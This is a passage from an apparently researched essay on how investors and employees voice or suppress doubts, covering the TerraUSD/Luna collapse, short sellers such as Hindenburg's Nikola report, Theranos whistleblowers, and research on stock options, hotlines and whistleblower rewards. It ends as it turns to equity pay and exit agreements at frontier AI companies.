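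Han (2024) describes a design that comes closer to showing cause and effect. It measures how a user's mood changes over a conversation on Bitcointalk, a cryptocurrency forum, and relates that change to the mood of the other participants. This removes lasting differences between users, but two people who talk on the day of a price crash may both become gloomier because of the crash. An experimenter could separate the influence of other users from that of events by inserting contrary posts into randomly chosen newsfeeds. Cookson and colleagues suggest something similar, citing a 2021 experiment by Levy in which news from the opposing political side reduced polarisation among Facebook users.

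### How TerraUSD was meant to hold its price

StockTwits users mostly follow companies that survive. But when TerraUSD and Luna, two linked cryptocurrencies, collapsed within a week in May 2022, their holders had to respond to evidence that the technology itself was failing.

TerraUSD, or UST, was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a fixed price, which for UST was one dollar. The largest stablecoins hold assets such as government debt to support their price. Terraform Labs, the company behind UST, relied instead on Luna, another cryptocurrency, which had no fixed price. Do Kwon and Daniel Shin founded the company in 2018 to build financial services and other applications on Terra, its own blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). The company introduced UST to increase activity on Terra. *Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, uses the blockchain's records to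 reconstruct the system and its collapse.

Anyone could swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or a dollar's worth of Luna for one UST. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna and sell the Luna for a profit of two cents. Each such swap destroyed one UST, and the shrinking supply was supposed to push the price back up.

The promise depended on demand for Luna. Redeeming $1 billion of UST creates 20 million new Luna when each is worth $50, but 2 billion when each is worth 50 cents. The new coins dilute the old ones and may push the price lower, in which case the next $1 billion of redemptions creates even more. Luna holders who expect this will sell early, which makes the price fall sooner. Traders call the result a death spiral. Liu and colleagues explain that it is not inevitable, because investors who already regard UST as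 a claim on Luna's value will have allowed for redemptions in the price. But the system must hold enough value to cover that claim, and the danger grows with the amount of UST.

The stablecoin UST grew quickly because of Anchor, a lending service on the Terra network that paid 19.5% interest on UST deposits. Borrowers did not pay nearly enough to cover this interest, and by April 2022 the subsidy that made up the difference had reached $6 million a day. *Anatomy of a Stablecoin's failure* (Briola, Vidal-Tomás and colleagues, 2022) calls the project's dependence on Anchor "vicious".

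### The warnings and the replies

Outsiders had described this weakness long before the collapse. In July 2021 the British economist Frances Coppola wrote that such self-correcting mechanisms fail when investors panic and all rush to leave. According to Business Insider, Kwon replied, "I don't debate the poor on Twitter". When several analysts later published long critiques of Luna, Kwon and a supporter at the research firm Delphi Digital answered them in detail. Many holders, who called themselves "Lunatics", were openly scornful. CryptoSlate's *Several Crypto Twitter analysts create LUNA “exposes,” Do Kwon responds* concluded that Kwon had answered all the criticisms, and noted that Luna had risen by 1,500% since July 2021. The price rise was poor evidence against the critics, who were asking what would happen when the price fell.

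On 22 April 2022, fifteen days before the run began, CoinDesk's *‘Built to Fail’?* (2022) reported that critics saw a "ticking time bomb" at the heart of the system. In a later CoinDesk column (2022), its writer said that about 17,000 people had read the article before the collapse. He also complained that crypto supporters dismiss critics as "FUDders", people who spread fear, uncertainty and doubt. Liu and colleagues found that withdrawals from Anchor rose and new deposits fell in the second half of April. The warnings may have had little to do with this, because cryptocurrency prices were falling generally and the Terra community had voted to reduce Anchor's interest rate from 1 May.

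Holders also had a reasonable basis for confidence, because UST had lost its peg to the dollar once before, in May 2021, and recovered. Liu and colleagues show that Terraform carried out nearly all the swaps that supported the price, and they cite a lawsuit by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that a trading firm, since identified as Jump Trading, bought UST to restore the peg. The public did not know about Terraform's role or the alleged purchases. Investors who saw the price return to a dollar appear to have concluded that the mechanism had passed a severe test, which would have been sensible if the mechanism had restored the peg without this help.

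In tweets dated 23 May, apparently also from 2021, Kwon called his critics "cockroaches" who appeared only in hard times. He also told followers that he had bought more Luna that year (*Terraform trial exhibit P-56*). He may have meant the purchase to persuade them, so it is weaker evidence of sincere belief than the mortgage managers' house purchases, which they made privately.

### The collapse

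On 7 May 2022 two large accounts withdrew 375 million UST from Anchor. Other traders could see this on the public blockchain and followed. Two days later Kwon tweeted "Deploying more capital — steady lads". That night Luna's total value fell to that of all the UST in circulation, and UST dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May UST was worth less than 20 cents and Luna almost nothing. Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of Do Kwon and the UST Stablecoin* (2025) estimates that 280,000 people lost money in South Korea alone.

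UST holders responded differently, although everyone could see the same transactions. Liu and colleagues found that wealthier and more experienced investors got out first and lost much less. Smaller holders left late, and some bought more UST on 9 and 10 May, when the price seemed to be settling below a dollar. Someone who pays 75 cents for a coin that will end up at either a dollar or nothing needs a better than 75% chance of recovery to expect a profit. Unless they were gambling for its own sake, these buyers probably believed the peg would return.

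Many supporters later blamed an attack. *Designed to fail*, a Risk.net article, reports that most crypto investors compared the collapse to George Soros's successful bet against the pound in 1992, although many people in the industry had thought it inevitable. Liu and colleagues found no sign that a single attacker had caused the run. They attribute it to several large holders acting on growing doubts that the system could last.

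It is harder to say what Kwon believed. In an interview reported in Blockworks' *Do Kwon*, he said his team "weren't particularly concerned" at first and that he should have understood the risks better. Liu and colleagues agree that the system was complex enough to confuse insiders. Yet Kwon knew about the hidden support in 2021, and in August 2025 he pleaded guilty to fraud in the United States. He may have expected UST to survive even as he lied about how it had survived so far.

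Fortune's *Meet FatManTerra, the Twitter user helping bring Terra's Do Kwon to justice* (2022) profiles a member of Terra's own forum who criticised Kwon under a joke name. Low-level insiders began to send him stories, and eventually an employee of Jump's crypto division told him that the firm had propped up Terra in May 2021. In this case, doubt had existed inside a company with an interest in hiding it, and it came out through someone who had given insiders no reason to fear for their jobs.

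### What the holders wrote

Researchers who looked for early signs of trouble in public posts mostly failed to find them. In *Cryptocurrency Turmoil*, Ferretti and Furini (2024) used software to score the tone of 244,312 tweets from April to June 2022. Overall, 34% were positive and 8% negative. The negative share jumped on 7 May, after the run had begun, and fell back after 13 May. The correlation between UST's price and the tone of the tweets was about 0.4, too weak to serve as a warning. *From HODL to MOON* (2023) found that Reddit posts mentioning the two coins also multiplied only after 8 May.

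The tweets are an imprecise record of what holders thought, because Ferretti and Furini collected anything that used words such as "crypto" or "blockchain", including posts by people who owned neither coin. They also noticed that positive tweets outnumbered negative ones on 12 May, one of the worst days of the collapse, and some of the positive tweets were advertisements or came from people glad they had never invested.

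Tjahyana (2022), in *Crisis Response Strategies During Cryptocurrency Crash*, followed the Lunatics, a community of Luna holders. On 11 May, while UST was falling towards 35 cents, Terra's official account offered them material to "combat misinformation", including a claim that no death spiral would follow if UST's total value exceeded Luna's. Negative mentions of Luna outnumbered positive ones by about two to one that day. The Lunatics' largest surge of positive posts came on 22 May, after the coins had become almost worthless. Members were urging one another to "burn", or permanently destroy, their Luna, hoping that scarcity would raise its price.

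By then many Lunatics had stopped trusting Kwon's judgement. He wanted to start a new blockchain, and they argued that burning coins was the better remedy. They disputed his plan but still assumed that the coin was worth saving. People who had given up on it had less reason to keep posting as Lunatics, so the optimism of those who remained may be due as much to pessimists leaving as to wishful thinking.

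A wider comparison suggests that some of the cheerfulness was deliberate. *Herding and investor sentiment after the cryptocurrency crash* (2024) compared how the tweets of crypto enthusiasts and more traditional investors changed after the 2022 crash. The enthusiasts' output rose by about one tweet a day relative to the other group's, and their tweets became less negative. The paper attributes this mainly to a collective effort to keep spirits up, under the slogan "wagmi", short for "we're all gonna make it". But the enthusiasts also expressed less joy than the traditional investors, as one might expect if they were encouraging others without feeling very hopeful themselves.

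Private interviews give a better idea of what lay behind the slogans. For *Bridging the gap*, Aebli and Silberstein-Bamford (2024) interviewed 28 crypto users within two months of the collapse, which had badly affected ten of them. Several described a false sense of safety, and one had believed she would become a crypto millionaire. Others said that the worship of leaders such as Kwon discouraged critical thinking. Nine of the 28 worked for Beethoven X, a separate trading platform whose users had lost money. One of them said, "We knew the risk, but maybe we didn't convey that enough". The team seems to have understood the risk but kept quiet about it, though the speaker did not say why. All the interviewees were looking back after the collapse, when it is easy to remember having had doubts, and Aebli herself worked for Beethoven X.

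### People paid to find failure

In a column on the supposed attack on UST, Morris (2022) argued that crypto would benefit from more investors who bet against weak projects, because they have "a profit motive for asking hard questions". In the stock market, such investors are called short sellers. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for, say, $50, and later buys one back to return to the lender. If the price has fallen to $20, he keeps $30, less the borrowing fee. If it has risen to $90, he loses $40, and his potential loss is unlimited. He therefore has a financial stake in failure, but he profits only if other investors come to share his doubts before he runs out of money.

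Some short sellers speed this up by publishing their findings. On 10 September 2020, the American firm Hindenburg Research released a report on Nikola, a company developing electric and hydrogen trucks. Nikola had gone public three months earlier and had briefly been worth more than Ford. Two days before the report, General Motors had agreed to take an 11% stake in it. Hindenburg disclosed that it was betting against the shares and accused Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of dozens of false statements.

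The most memorable accusation concerned a 2018 video of the company's first truck, the Nikola One, moving along a desert road. Relying partly on text messages from a former employee, Hindenburg reported that the truck could not propel itself and that Nikola had towed it up a hill and let it roll down. Nikola replied that it had never said the truck was moving under its own power, only that it was "in motion". Nikola had thus conceded the main point, so even readers who distrusted Hindenburg's motives could accept it.

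Milton resigned within two weeks, and that November General Motors dropped its plan to take a stake. In December 2021 Nikola agreed to pay $125 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. In October 2022 a jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud, and acquitted him of another securities fraud charge. He received a four-year prison sentence but remained free during his appeal, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, a month after Nikola filed for bankruptcy. Nikola did eventually build working trucks, so Hindenburg's evidence was much stronger on Milton's 2020 claims than on what the company's engineers might later achieve.

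Famous successes like Nikola are weak evidence about short sellers in general. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that US regulators later penalised for misstating their accounts. They measured how much of each company's stock investors had sold short, beyond what its size and other characteristics would predict. This excess rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose most in the worst cases. Heavier short selling was also associated with faster discovery, and with less inflated share prices while the false accounts remained uncorrected.

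These results show that short sellers often notice misreporting early, but a company's investors need to know how often heavy short selling means that the accounts are false. Suppose that 2% of companies misreport, and that short sellers bet heavily against 30% of those and 5% of honest companies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a heavily shorted company is misreporting is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.049), or 11%. In this invented example, a heavily shorted company is more than five times as likely to be misreporting as the average company, yet about nine in ten heavily shorted companies have honest accounts. Many of those may simply be overpriced, which is a legitimate reason to bet against them.

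The more serious complaint is that short sellers can profit from false alarms. A short seller who publishes a frightening report and buys back the shares the next morning needs readers to believe it for only a day. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, tested for this using 1,720 pseudonymous attacks published between 2010 and 2017 on medium-sized and large companies. Share prices typically fell after an attack and then rebounded sharply, and Mitts found unusual options trading around the attacks, which suggests that somebody was profiting from the temporary fall. He estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. Investors can overreact to a true report, so a rebound does not prove that the report was false, but rebounds across so many attacks are hard to explain if most of the reports were sound.

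Mitts argues that pseudonyms make this possible. He compared writing styles and found authors who had lost the market's trust and then returned under new names. Hindenburg published under the same name for years, so after a false alarm, fewer people would have read its next report. The insiders who wrote to FatManTerra would probably have stayed silent without a pseudonymous critic to write to, but pseudonyms also let manipulators escape their past records. When readers cannot identify the author, an accusation is most useful if it includes something anyone can check, such as the slope of a road.

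## Company fraud: stock options, hotlines and rewards for reporting

Hindenburg's report on Nikola drew on text messages from a former employee. Outsiders who suspect a product is failing often need such help because the test results stay inside the company. Employees who provide it become whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. They risk their jobs and sometimes large shareholdings.

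### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which promised to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and investors came to value it at $9 billion. Theranos told them that its own machines could run over 200 tests. Erika Cheung, who worked in its laboratory, later testified that its Edison machine never handled more than 12. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, she said the company ran most tests on other manufacturers' equipment, some of which it had altered to take smaller samples.

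Cheung and her colleague Tyler Shultz both joined Theranos in 2013, soon after university. In The Stanford Daily's *Theranos whistleblowers reflect on failure of the Silicon Valley 'unicorn'* (2019), each describes falling in love with Holmes's vision. Their experience in the laboratory changed their minds within months.

In November 2013, a month after she arrived, Cheung found that an Edison was failing its quality checks for vitamin D. The laboratory's rules barred her from using a failing machine on patients' samples. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's second-in-command, replied by email that the performance was "beyond unacceptable", and Holmes asked how fast they could fix it. A colleague then left out some of the data so that the machine appeared to pass, and Theranos ran a patient's sample on it. Cheung testified that staff often dropped inconvenient results and that nobody had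 defined which results counted as outliers. She also testified that some thyroid and testosterone tests failed half the time, Courthouse News reported.

Shultz's team tested its own members for syphilis, and more than 20% received a false positive. Theranos approved the test anyway. When Shultz finally saw inside the device, he found a pipette on a robotic arm, assembled from parts that anyone could buy. He recalls in *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025) that it was an "open secret" among the staff that the technology did not exist.

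Shultz and Cheung both raised their concerns inside the company first. Shultz spoke to colleagues, managers, a vice president and Holmes herself. On 11 April 2014 he emailed Holmes to complain that Theranos had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. She forwarded the email to Balwani, who replied that Shultz did not understand basic mathematics, and Shultz resigned. Cheung took her concerns to Balwani the same month. He asked what qualified her to raise them and whether she wanted to work there, and she resigned too. They also told Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but he did not believe them.

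While he still worked at Theranos, Shultz had also written to New York state regulators under a false name. In 2015 he and Cheung spoke to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter, and Cheung also contacted the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Theranos responded with lawyers and private investigators. A man waited in a car all day outside Cheung's new workplace to hand her a threatening letter. When Shultz went to see his grandfather, company lawyers were already in the house with documents that would have withdrawn his claims. He refused to sign them, and his legal bills reached nearly half a million dollars.

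The Journal began publishing that autumn. After federal inspections, Theranos cancelled every result from its own machines and closed its laboratories. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four charges of defrauding investors and acquitted her on four that concerned patients. Another jury convicted Balwani. The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Holmes* (2025) upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million. Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge* reports that the US Supreme Court has declined to hear Balwani's appeal.

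If the failure was an open secret in the laboratory, many staff were practising strategic silence. But Skeet, in *A Conversation with Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz*, stresses that many employees spoke up and that the company overlooked them, shut them down or dismissed them. By Shultz's account, the manager responsible for checking the tests told Holmes that the product was not ready, and Holmes fired her. Firing doubters is a fast form of sorting, and it also shows the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for objecting.

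It is harder to say how much of George Shultz's confidence came from his stake in the company. He had invested early, lent the company his reputation and recruited famous friends to its board, so he had several reasons to want the technology to work. But he was also badly misinformed. He told his grandson that army medical helicopters in Afghanistan were using the devices and that surgeons were calling them revolutionary. Someone with no stake might also have believed Holmes if he had heard the same stories and never visited the laboratory.

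Shultz and Cheung blame secrecy, dismissals and lawyers for the silence around them, and say little about shares. They had been at the company for less than a year and probably had less to lose than senior colleagues. Finding out whether owning more of a company makes people less willing to report fraud there requires studying many companies.

### Do stock options buy silence?

Companies that falsify their accounts usually do it to raise the share price. Employees with stock options gain from the higher price while the fraud stays hidden, so they have a reason to say nothing. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) looks for signs of this in 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. It measures the options each company granted to its ordinary staff as a percentage of all its shares. The table gives the averages,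 as summarized by Posner, a legal commentator.

| Companies and period | Options granted to ordinary staff (% of shares) |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49 |
| Misreporting companies, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Comparison companies | 1.62 |
| Misreporting companies with a whistleblower | 1.37 |
| Misreporting companies without one | 2.44 |

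While the misreporting lasted, these companies granted about 50% more options than the comparison companies. Among the misreporting companies, those without a whistleblower granted 78% more than those with one. The overall figure of 2.49% is higher than the average for either group, so the two averages must cover slightly different companies or years. Options that staff already held covered 6.14% of the shares at companies where nobody blew the whistle and 3.47% where somebody did. One of the researchers told The Wall Street Journal that companies "compensate you for not speaking up."

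In a published discussion of Call and colleagues' paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues also use the word "circumstantial", because they could not observe why any employee spoke or kept quiet.

The table shows that misreporting companies were already granting 2.17% before the misreporting began. If the comparison companies' grants were steady over time, nearly two-thirds of the gap between the two groups already existed by then. Something else, such as rapid growth or ambitious bosses, may have led to both generous option grants and false accounts. *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2022) found that the links between accounting staff's incentives and the quality of the accounts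 were stronger where senior executives' own contracts gave them more reason to misreport. Studying junior employees' options without considering their bosses' pay could therefore mislead.

It is easier to believe that options keep employees quiet, whatever managers intend, than that managers hand them out for that purpose. Buying silence this way would be expensive, since a company would have to pay thousands of people to silence the few who have seen the real figures. Options could also reduce reporting without anyone knowingly staying silent. Employees with valuable options may not want to notice a fraud, and generous option pay attracts optimists who would be slow to suspect one.

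The study could also understate the effect, because it includes only companies that shareholders sued. A company where options kept everyone quiet and the fraud never came out would be missing from the sample.

### When employees can sell first

An experiment can remove the problem of sorting by assigning different options to similar people. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working draft by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports such an experiment with 211 people who had received stock options at work. The participants read about a department manager who discovers that the head of his division is recording everyday expenses as assets, which inflates the company's profits. Options make up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay.

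The researchers varied the vesting date and the exercise price of the options. The first quarter of the options would vest either the next day or in four years. The shares traded at $30, and the options gave a right to buy them at either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which made them worthless for the time being. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

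People with valuable options that were about to vest were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04. We would expect the opposite if options simply discouraged reporting. People with worthless options that were years from vesting came next, at 5.80, and the other two groups averaged roughly 5.4. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop the damage to the company quickly.

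A less flattering explanation is that these people could sell their stock before they reported. Among participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell it on discovering the fraud. Of those asked, 85% knew that this would be insider trading, the crime of trading on information the public does not have. The explanation is not proven, because people who planned to sell were no more likely than others to say they would report.

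The researchers also questioned 216 other employees, who averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for the option holders. This difference, which the draft treats as support for Sloan's doubts, is weak evidence and could be due to chance. More than half of the comparison group had held options at some time, and the researchers recruited it separately instead of assigning people to groups at random. Ticking a box about an imaginary fraud also carries no risk, which probably explains why every group scored near the top of the scale. In a real company, people with millions of dollars in options might behave quite differently.

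Restricted stock, meaning shares that an employee cannot sell until a set date, prevents managers from selling before they report fraud. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared it with ordinary shares in an experiment. With large rewards for whistleblowing, restricted stock could make managers more likely to report than ordinary shares did. Without large rewards, it could make reporting systems less effective. This makes sense if managers treat reporting and selling as alternatives. A manager who can sell today can avoid a loss without reporting, but one who cannot sell will lose money if the share price falls, so to report he needs either a reward that makes up for the loss or a strong wish to stop the fraud.

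Whether a company is public or private also seems to matter. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022) found that people in public companies tended to be more willing to report when their restricted stock would vest later, while people in private companies tended to be more willing when it would vest sooner. With results this mixed, it is hard to predict from the size of someone's holding whether he will stay silent. One would also have to know when he can sell and what he would get for reporting.

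### Hotlines

Shultz and Cheung complained to the people who ran Theranos, who had the most to lose if the complaints were true. Many companies give staff another route by paying an outside provider to run a hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses one provider's records of nearly two million reports from over 1,000 publicly traded US companies.

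The companies with more reports from staff had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. To see how this could happen, suppose two companies each have 20 serious problems in a year. At the first, staff report 12 and managers fix 9, which leaves 11 for regulators and lawyers to find. At the second, staff report 3 and managers fix 2, which leaves 18.

But the hotlines and reports were not assigned at random. Honest managers would receive more reports because staff trust them, and they would also commit fewer offences. More reports would then be associated with fewer fines even if the hotline had no effect. A company could test the hotline's effect by publicising it in randomly chosen branches and comparing them with the rest a few years later.

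Experiments suggest that hotlines help, but only if somebody acts on the reports. In *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a reporting system seemed to weaken people's own motivation to follow the rules. But when punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report and misconduct fell substantially. Misconduct spread quickly from person to person where no reporting system existed or nobody used it.

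Companies often do nothing when employees report fraud to them. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined lawsuits by employees who accused their companies of defrauding the US government. According to the employees, most companies had ignored the problem when told about it, 10% had tried to cover it up, and only 6% had opened an internal investigation. These figures leave out complaints that companies resolved, since those employees had no reason to sue. They do show that employees who sue have often reported the problem to their employer first.

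### Anonymous reports

Anonymity should make reporting safer, but it offers less protection when few people could have sent the report. Shultz had heard that his team at Theranos shrank from about 20 people to about 8 before he joined. If only eight people know about a false syphilis result, an anonymous report about it leaves eight suspects. Shultz had already emailed his doubts to Holmes, and although he called Carreyrou on a prepaid phone bought with cash, Theranos suspected him within weeks.

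The SEC encourages employees who find a serious problem to tell their employer before they contact the agency. But an employee who has complained openly at work will be the first suspect if a regulator later receives an anonymous tip.

Anonymity also makes a report harder to believe and follow up. In Michigan Public's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022), Carreyrou says he could not have broken the story without Shultz, Cheung and a third whistleblower, Adam Rosendorff. Shultz and Cheung mattered because they could corroborate what he had heard. A reporter who knows his sources can ask them further questions and check that they have not all heard the same rumour, while keeping their names secret from everyone else. According to The Irish Times' *Theranos*, several other Theranos whistleblowers have never come forward publicly, so the two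 famous ones may not be typical of how people there reported.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases between 1978 and 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) had sought anonymity. All four were anonymous at first, but two were later named against their wishes. Beri and Baker warn that the 13% is unlikely to hold for whistleblowers in general, because a case with a named hero makes a better news story. They also suspect that some of the whistleblowers were too distressed to plan how to protect themselves.

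Employees can express doubts without reporting anything, for example when they rate their employer. If ratings fell before a scandal became public, they could serve as an early warning. Makridis and Zhou, in *Firm Reputation Following Financial Misconduct*, found that employee satisfaction fell after companies' misconduct was announced, especially among staff with less education and those who had joined more recently. That fall may have little to do with what the staff knew, because people who read that their employer has misstated its accounts have good reason to worry about their pay and jobs. To test whether ratings give early warning, a study would have to use only ratings from before the announcement and compare them with ratings at similar companies that did nothing wrong.

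### Cash rewards

US law offers some whistleblowers money. The False Claims Act of 1863 lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Since 2011, the SEC has paid people whose information leads to penalties 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Call and colleagues studied lawsuits from before the SEC rewards could have had much effect.

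Dey and colleagues studied three federal appeals court decisions, made at different times, that increased what False Claims Act whistleblowers could expect to receive in the districts under those courts. They compared the change in lawsuits in these districts with the change elsewhere over the same period, so anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession, would cancel out. The decisions also depended partly on chance, because three randomly selected judges heard each appeal. This makes the study closer to an experiment than a simple comparison of places with and without rewards, which would prove little because such places differ in many other ways.

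After the decisions, the affected districts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, which suggests that it found more worth pursuing. The share of cases that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. These results are evidence against the view of critics who expect such lawsuits to come from opportunists with weak cases. Bigger rewards also did not lead more employees to go to the authorities without first reporting the problem inside their company. The study covers more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012, all about fraud against the government, so it does not cover companies that deceived only private customers. It compares larger rewards with smaller ones and does not show what happens when a country introduces rewards.

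A study by Wilde also suggests that tips are often sound. POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* reports that the tips typically concerned companies that were significantly more likely to have misreported before the tip. Some of the cases were trivial, but in others the government needed the whistleblower's information to bring a case.

Rewards may lead people who would have reported a fraud because it was wrong to consider whether reporting pays. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment in which Berger, Perreault and Wainberg gave 166 graduate accounting students various fraud scenarios. The students thought people would be more likely to report when a reward was available. But the researchers warn that a reward scheme may discourage reporting in cases that do not qualify.

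In another experiment, researchers increased the payment offered for reporting. According to Carrier Management (2015), the increase made participants more willing to report if they had been offered money from the start, but not if they had been offered none at first. Taylor, one of the researchers, concluded that the first offer had turned reporting into an economic decision, and that a payment employees consider too small could discourage them from reporting. She recommended that companies concentrate on protecting people from retaliation.

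*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), however, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards significantly increased reporting and did not substantially weaken people's motivation from expected social approval or disapproval. Together with the lawsuits, this suggests that rewards usually prompt more reports than they discourage, at least when they are large. Small or uncertain rewards are a riskier policy.

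### Can a reward outweigh a stake?

An employee with options has to set any reward against what the options would have been worth. Suppose that A is the award she can expect on average, and M is the amount she would personally give up to see the fraud stopped. On the other side, V is the value of her options if the fraud stays hidden until she can sell, *p* is the chance that it comes out anyway before then, and L is the income she loses through retaliation. Reporting is worthwhile for her if

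A + M > (1 − *p*)V + L.

Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect an award of about $140,000. They put her loss of income at up to $6,500 a year, or $65,000 over ten years. If, to use invented numbers, her options are worth $80,000 and there is a 25% chance that the fraud comes out anyway, reporting costs her an expected $60,000 in options and $65,000 in income, a total of $125,000. The expected award exceeds this by $15,000, so she would come out ahead even if she did not care about the fraud. Without an award, she would have to care enough to give up $125,000.

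If her options are worth $400,000, reporting costs her $365,000, and the same award leaves her $225,000 short. A fixed reward would therefore do least to persuade the people with the largest stakes, who are often senior and may know the most. Awards that rise with the penalty help, because a large company with valuable options may also pay a large fine. The chance to sell first also matters a lot, because an employee who has already sold loses nothing if the share price falls, so V drops out of the formula.

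Someone deciding whether to report fraud cannot count on receiving the average award, or any award at all. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and other reports and gave awards to 47 people. These figures do not give the probability that a good tip earns money, because awards can take years and most tips lead nowhere. Legal bills also come due long before any award. Shultz filed a claim with the SEC in his early twenties and was still waiting a decade later. His parents had been prepared to sell their house to pay his lawyers, and an average False Claims Act award would have covered less than a third of his legal bills.

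Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift through tens of thousands of tips a year. They argue that false tips do the most harm when they lead to a fine, because a company that expects to be fined whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it.

### What whistleblowers lose

Retaliation is common among the whistleblowers researchers can study. In the lawsuits Dey and colleagues examined, only 21% of employees said the company had not retaliated. More than a third said it had fired them, about 16% reported harassment and about 10% threats. An earlier study by Dyck and colleagues covered just 17 employees who had exposed corporate fraud. In 82% of those cases, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

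Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their 30 cases. The sources do not always record what happened, so the lower figure assumes no retaliation in the unclear cases and the higher figure assumes there was some. At least four of the whistleblowers received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%. One of those it helped was Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million after exposing a US energy company and became a well-known campaigner.

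All three studies probably overstate the danger of an ordinary complaint, because an employee whose manager thanks him and fixes the problem rarely sues or attracts publicity. But the fear of retaliation may be strongest in the cases that matter most, where the company cannot fix the problem without admitting that its main product does not work.

Whistleblowers' long-term losses appear smaller than the worst anecdotes suggest. Dey and colleagues matched whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' incomes were between 7.3% and 8.6% lower than those of their matches. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or trouble with the law. They also traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. On average, these whistleblowers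 found work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one.

The researchers estimated each person's income from the typical income of their neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but kept his house would appear to have lost nothing. The people with a profile on a networking site may also be those whose careers had recovered. Even if the average award makes up for the average loss, it may not help those who lose most.

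### Why some people report anyway

In at least 87% of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also appeared to hold a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Because whistleblowers have a reason to describe themselves as principled, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and looked at what colleagues in the same position had done. Kesselheim and colleagues found similar motives among 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons even though the law entitled them to a share of the proceeds.

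Only four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them. Most therefore had no reward to tempt them, and the 27% does not show that rewards are unimportant. The sample also includes only people whose reports succeeded, so the 87% is not evidence that whistleblowers are more moral than colleagues who stay silent. Some of those colleagues may have felt just as strongly but had a mortgage, a sick child or a larger block of unvested shares.

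Of the 30, at least 43% feared retaliation before they reported, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Neither anonymity nor money directly removes that doubt. An employee who expects nothing to happen has little reason to take even a small risk, and Theranos gave its staff plenty of reasons to expect nothing.

Whistleblowers tend to try elsewhere when their first report fails. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Shultz also went from his managers to the press, and has since said he wishes he had gone directly to the SEC.

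## Equity at AI companies and the freedom to criticise them

Theranos used secrecy, dismissals and lawyers to keep its staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI also pressured departing employees to stay quiet by threatening, in its exit papers, to take away shares they had already earned. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models, pay their staff largely in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Few outsiders know how an unreleased model behaves, so a contract that silences staff can prevent the public from hearing about a safety concern at all.

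### How AI companies pay their staff

According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay. Workers accept a lower starting salary in return for shares that could be worth millions if the company succeeds. The shares usually vest over several years. A researcher who receives $1.6 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $800,000 if she leaves after two. Resigning in protest can therefore be expensive, as it was for Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

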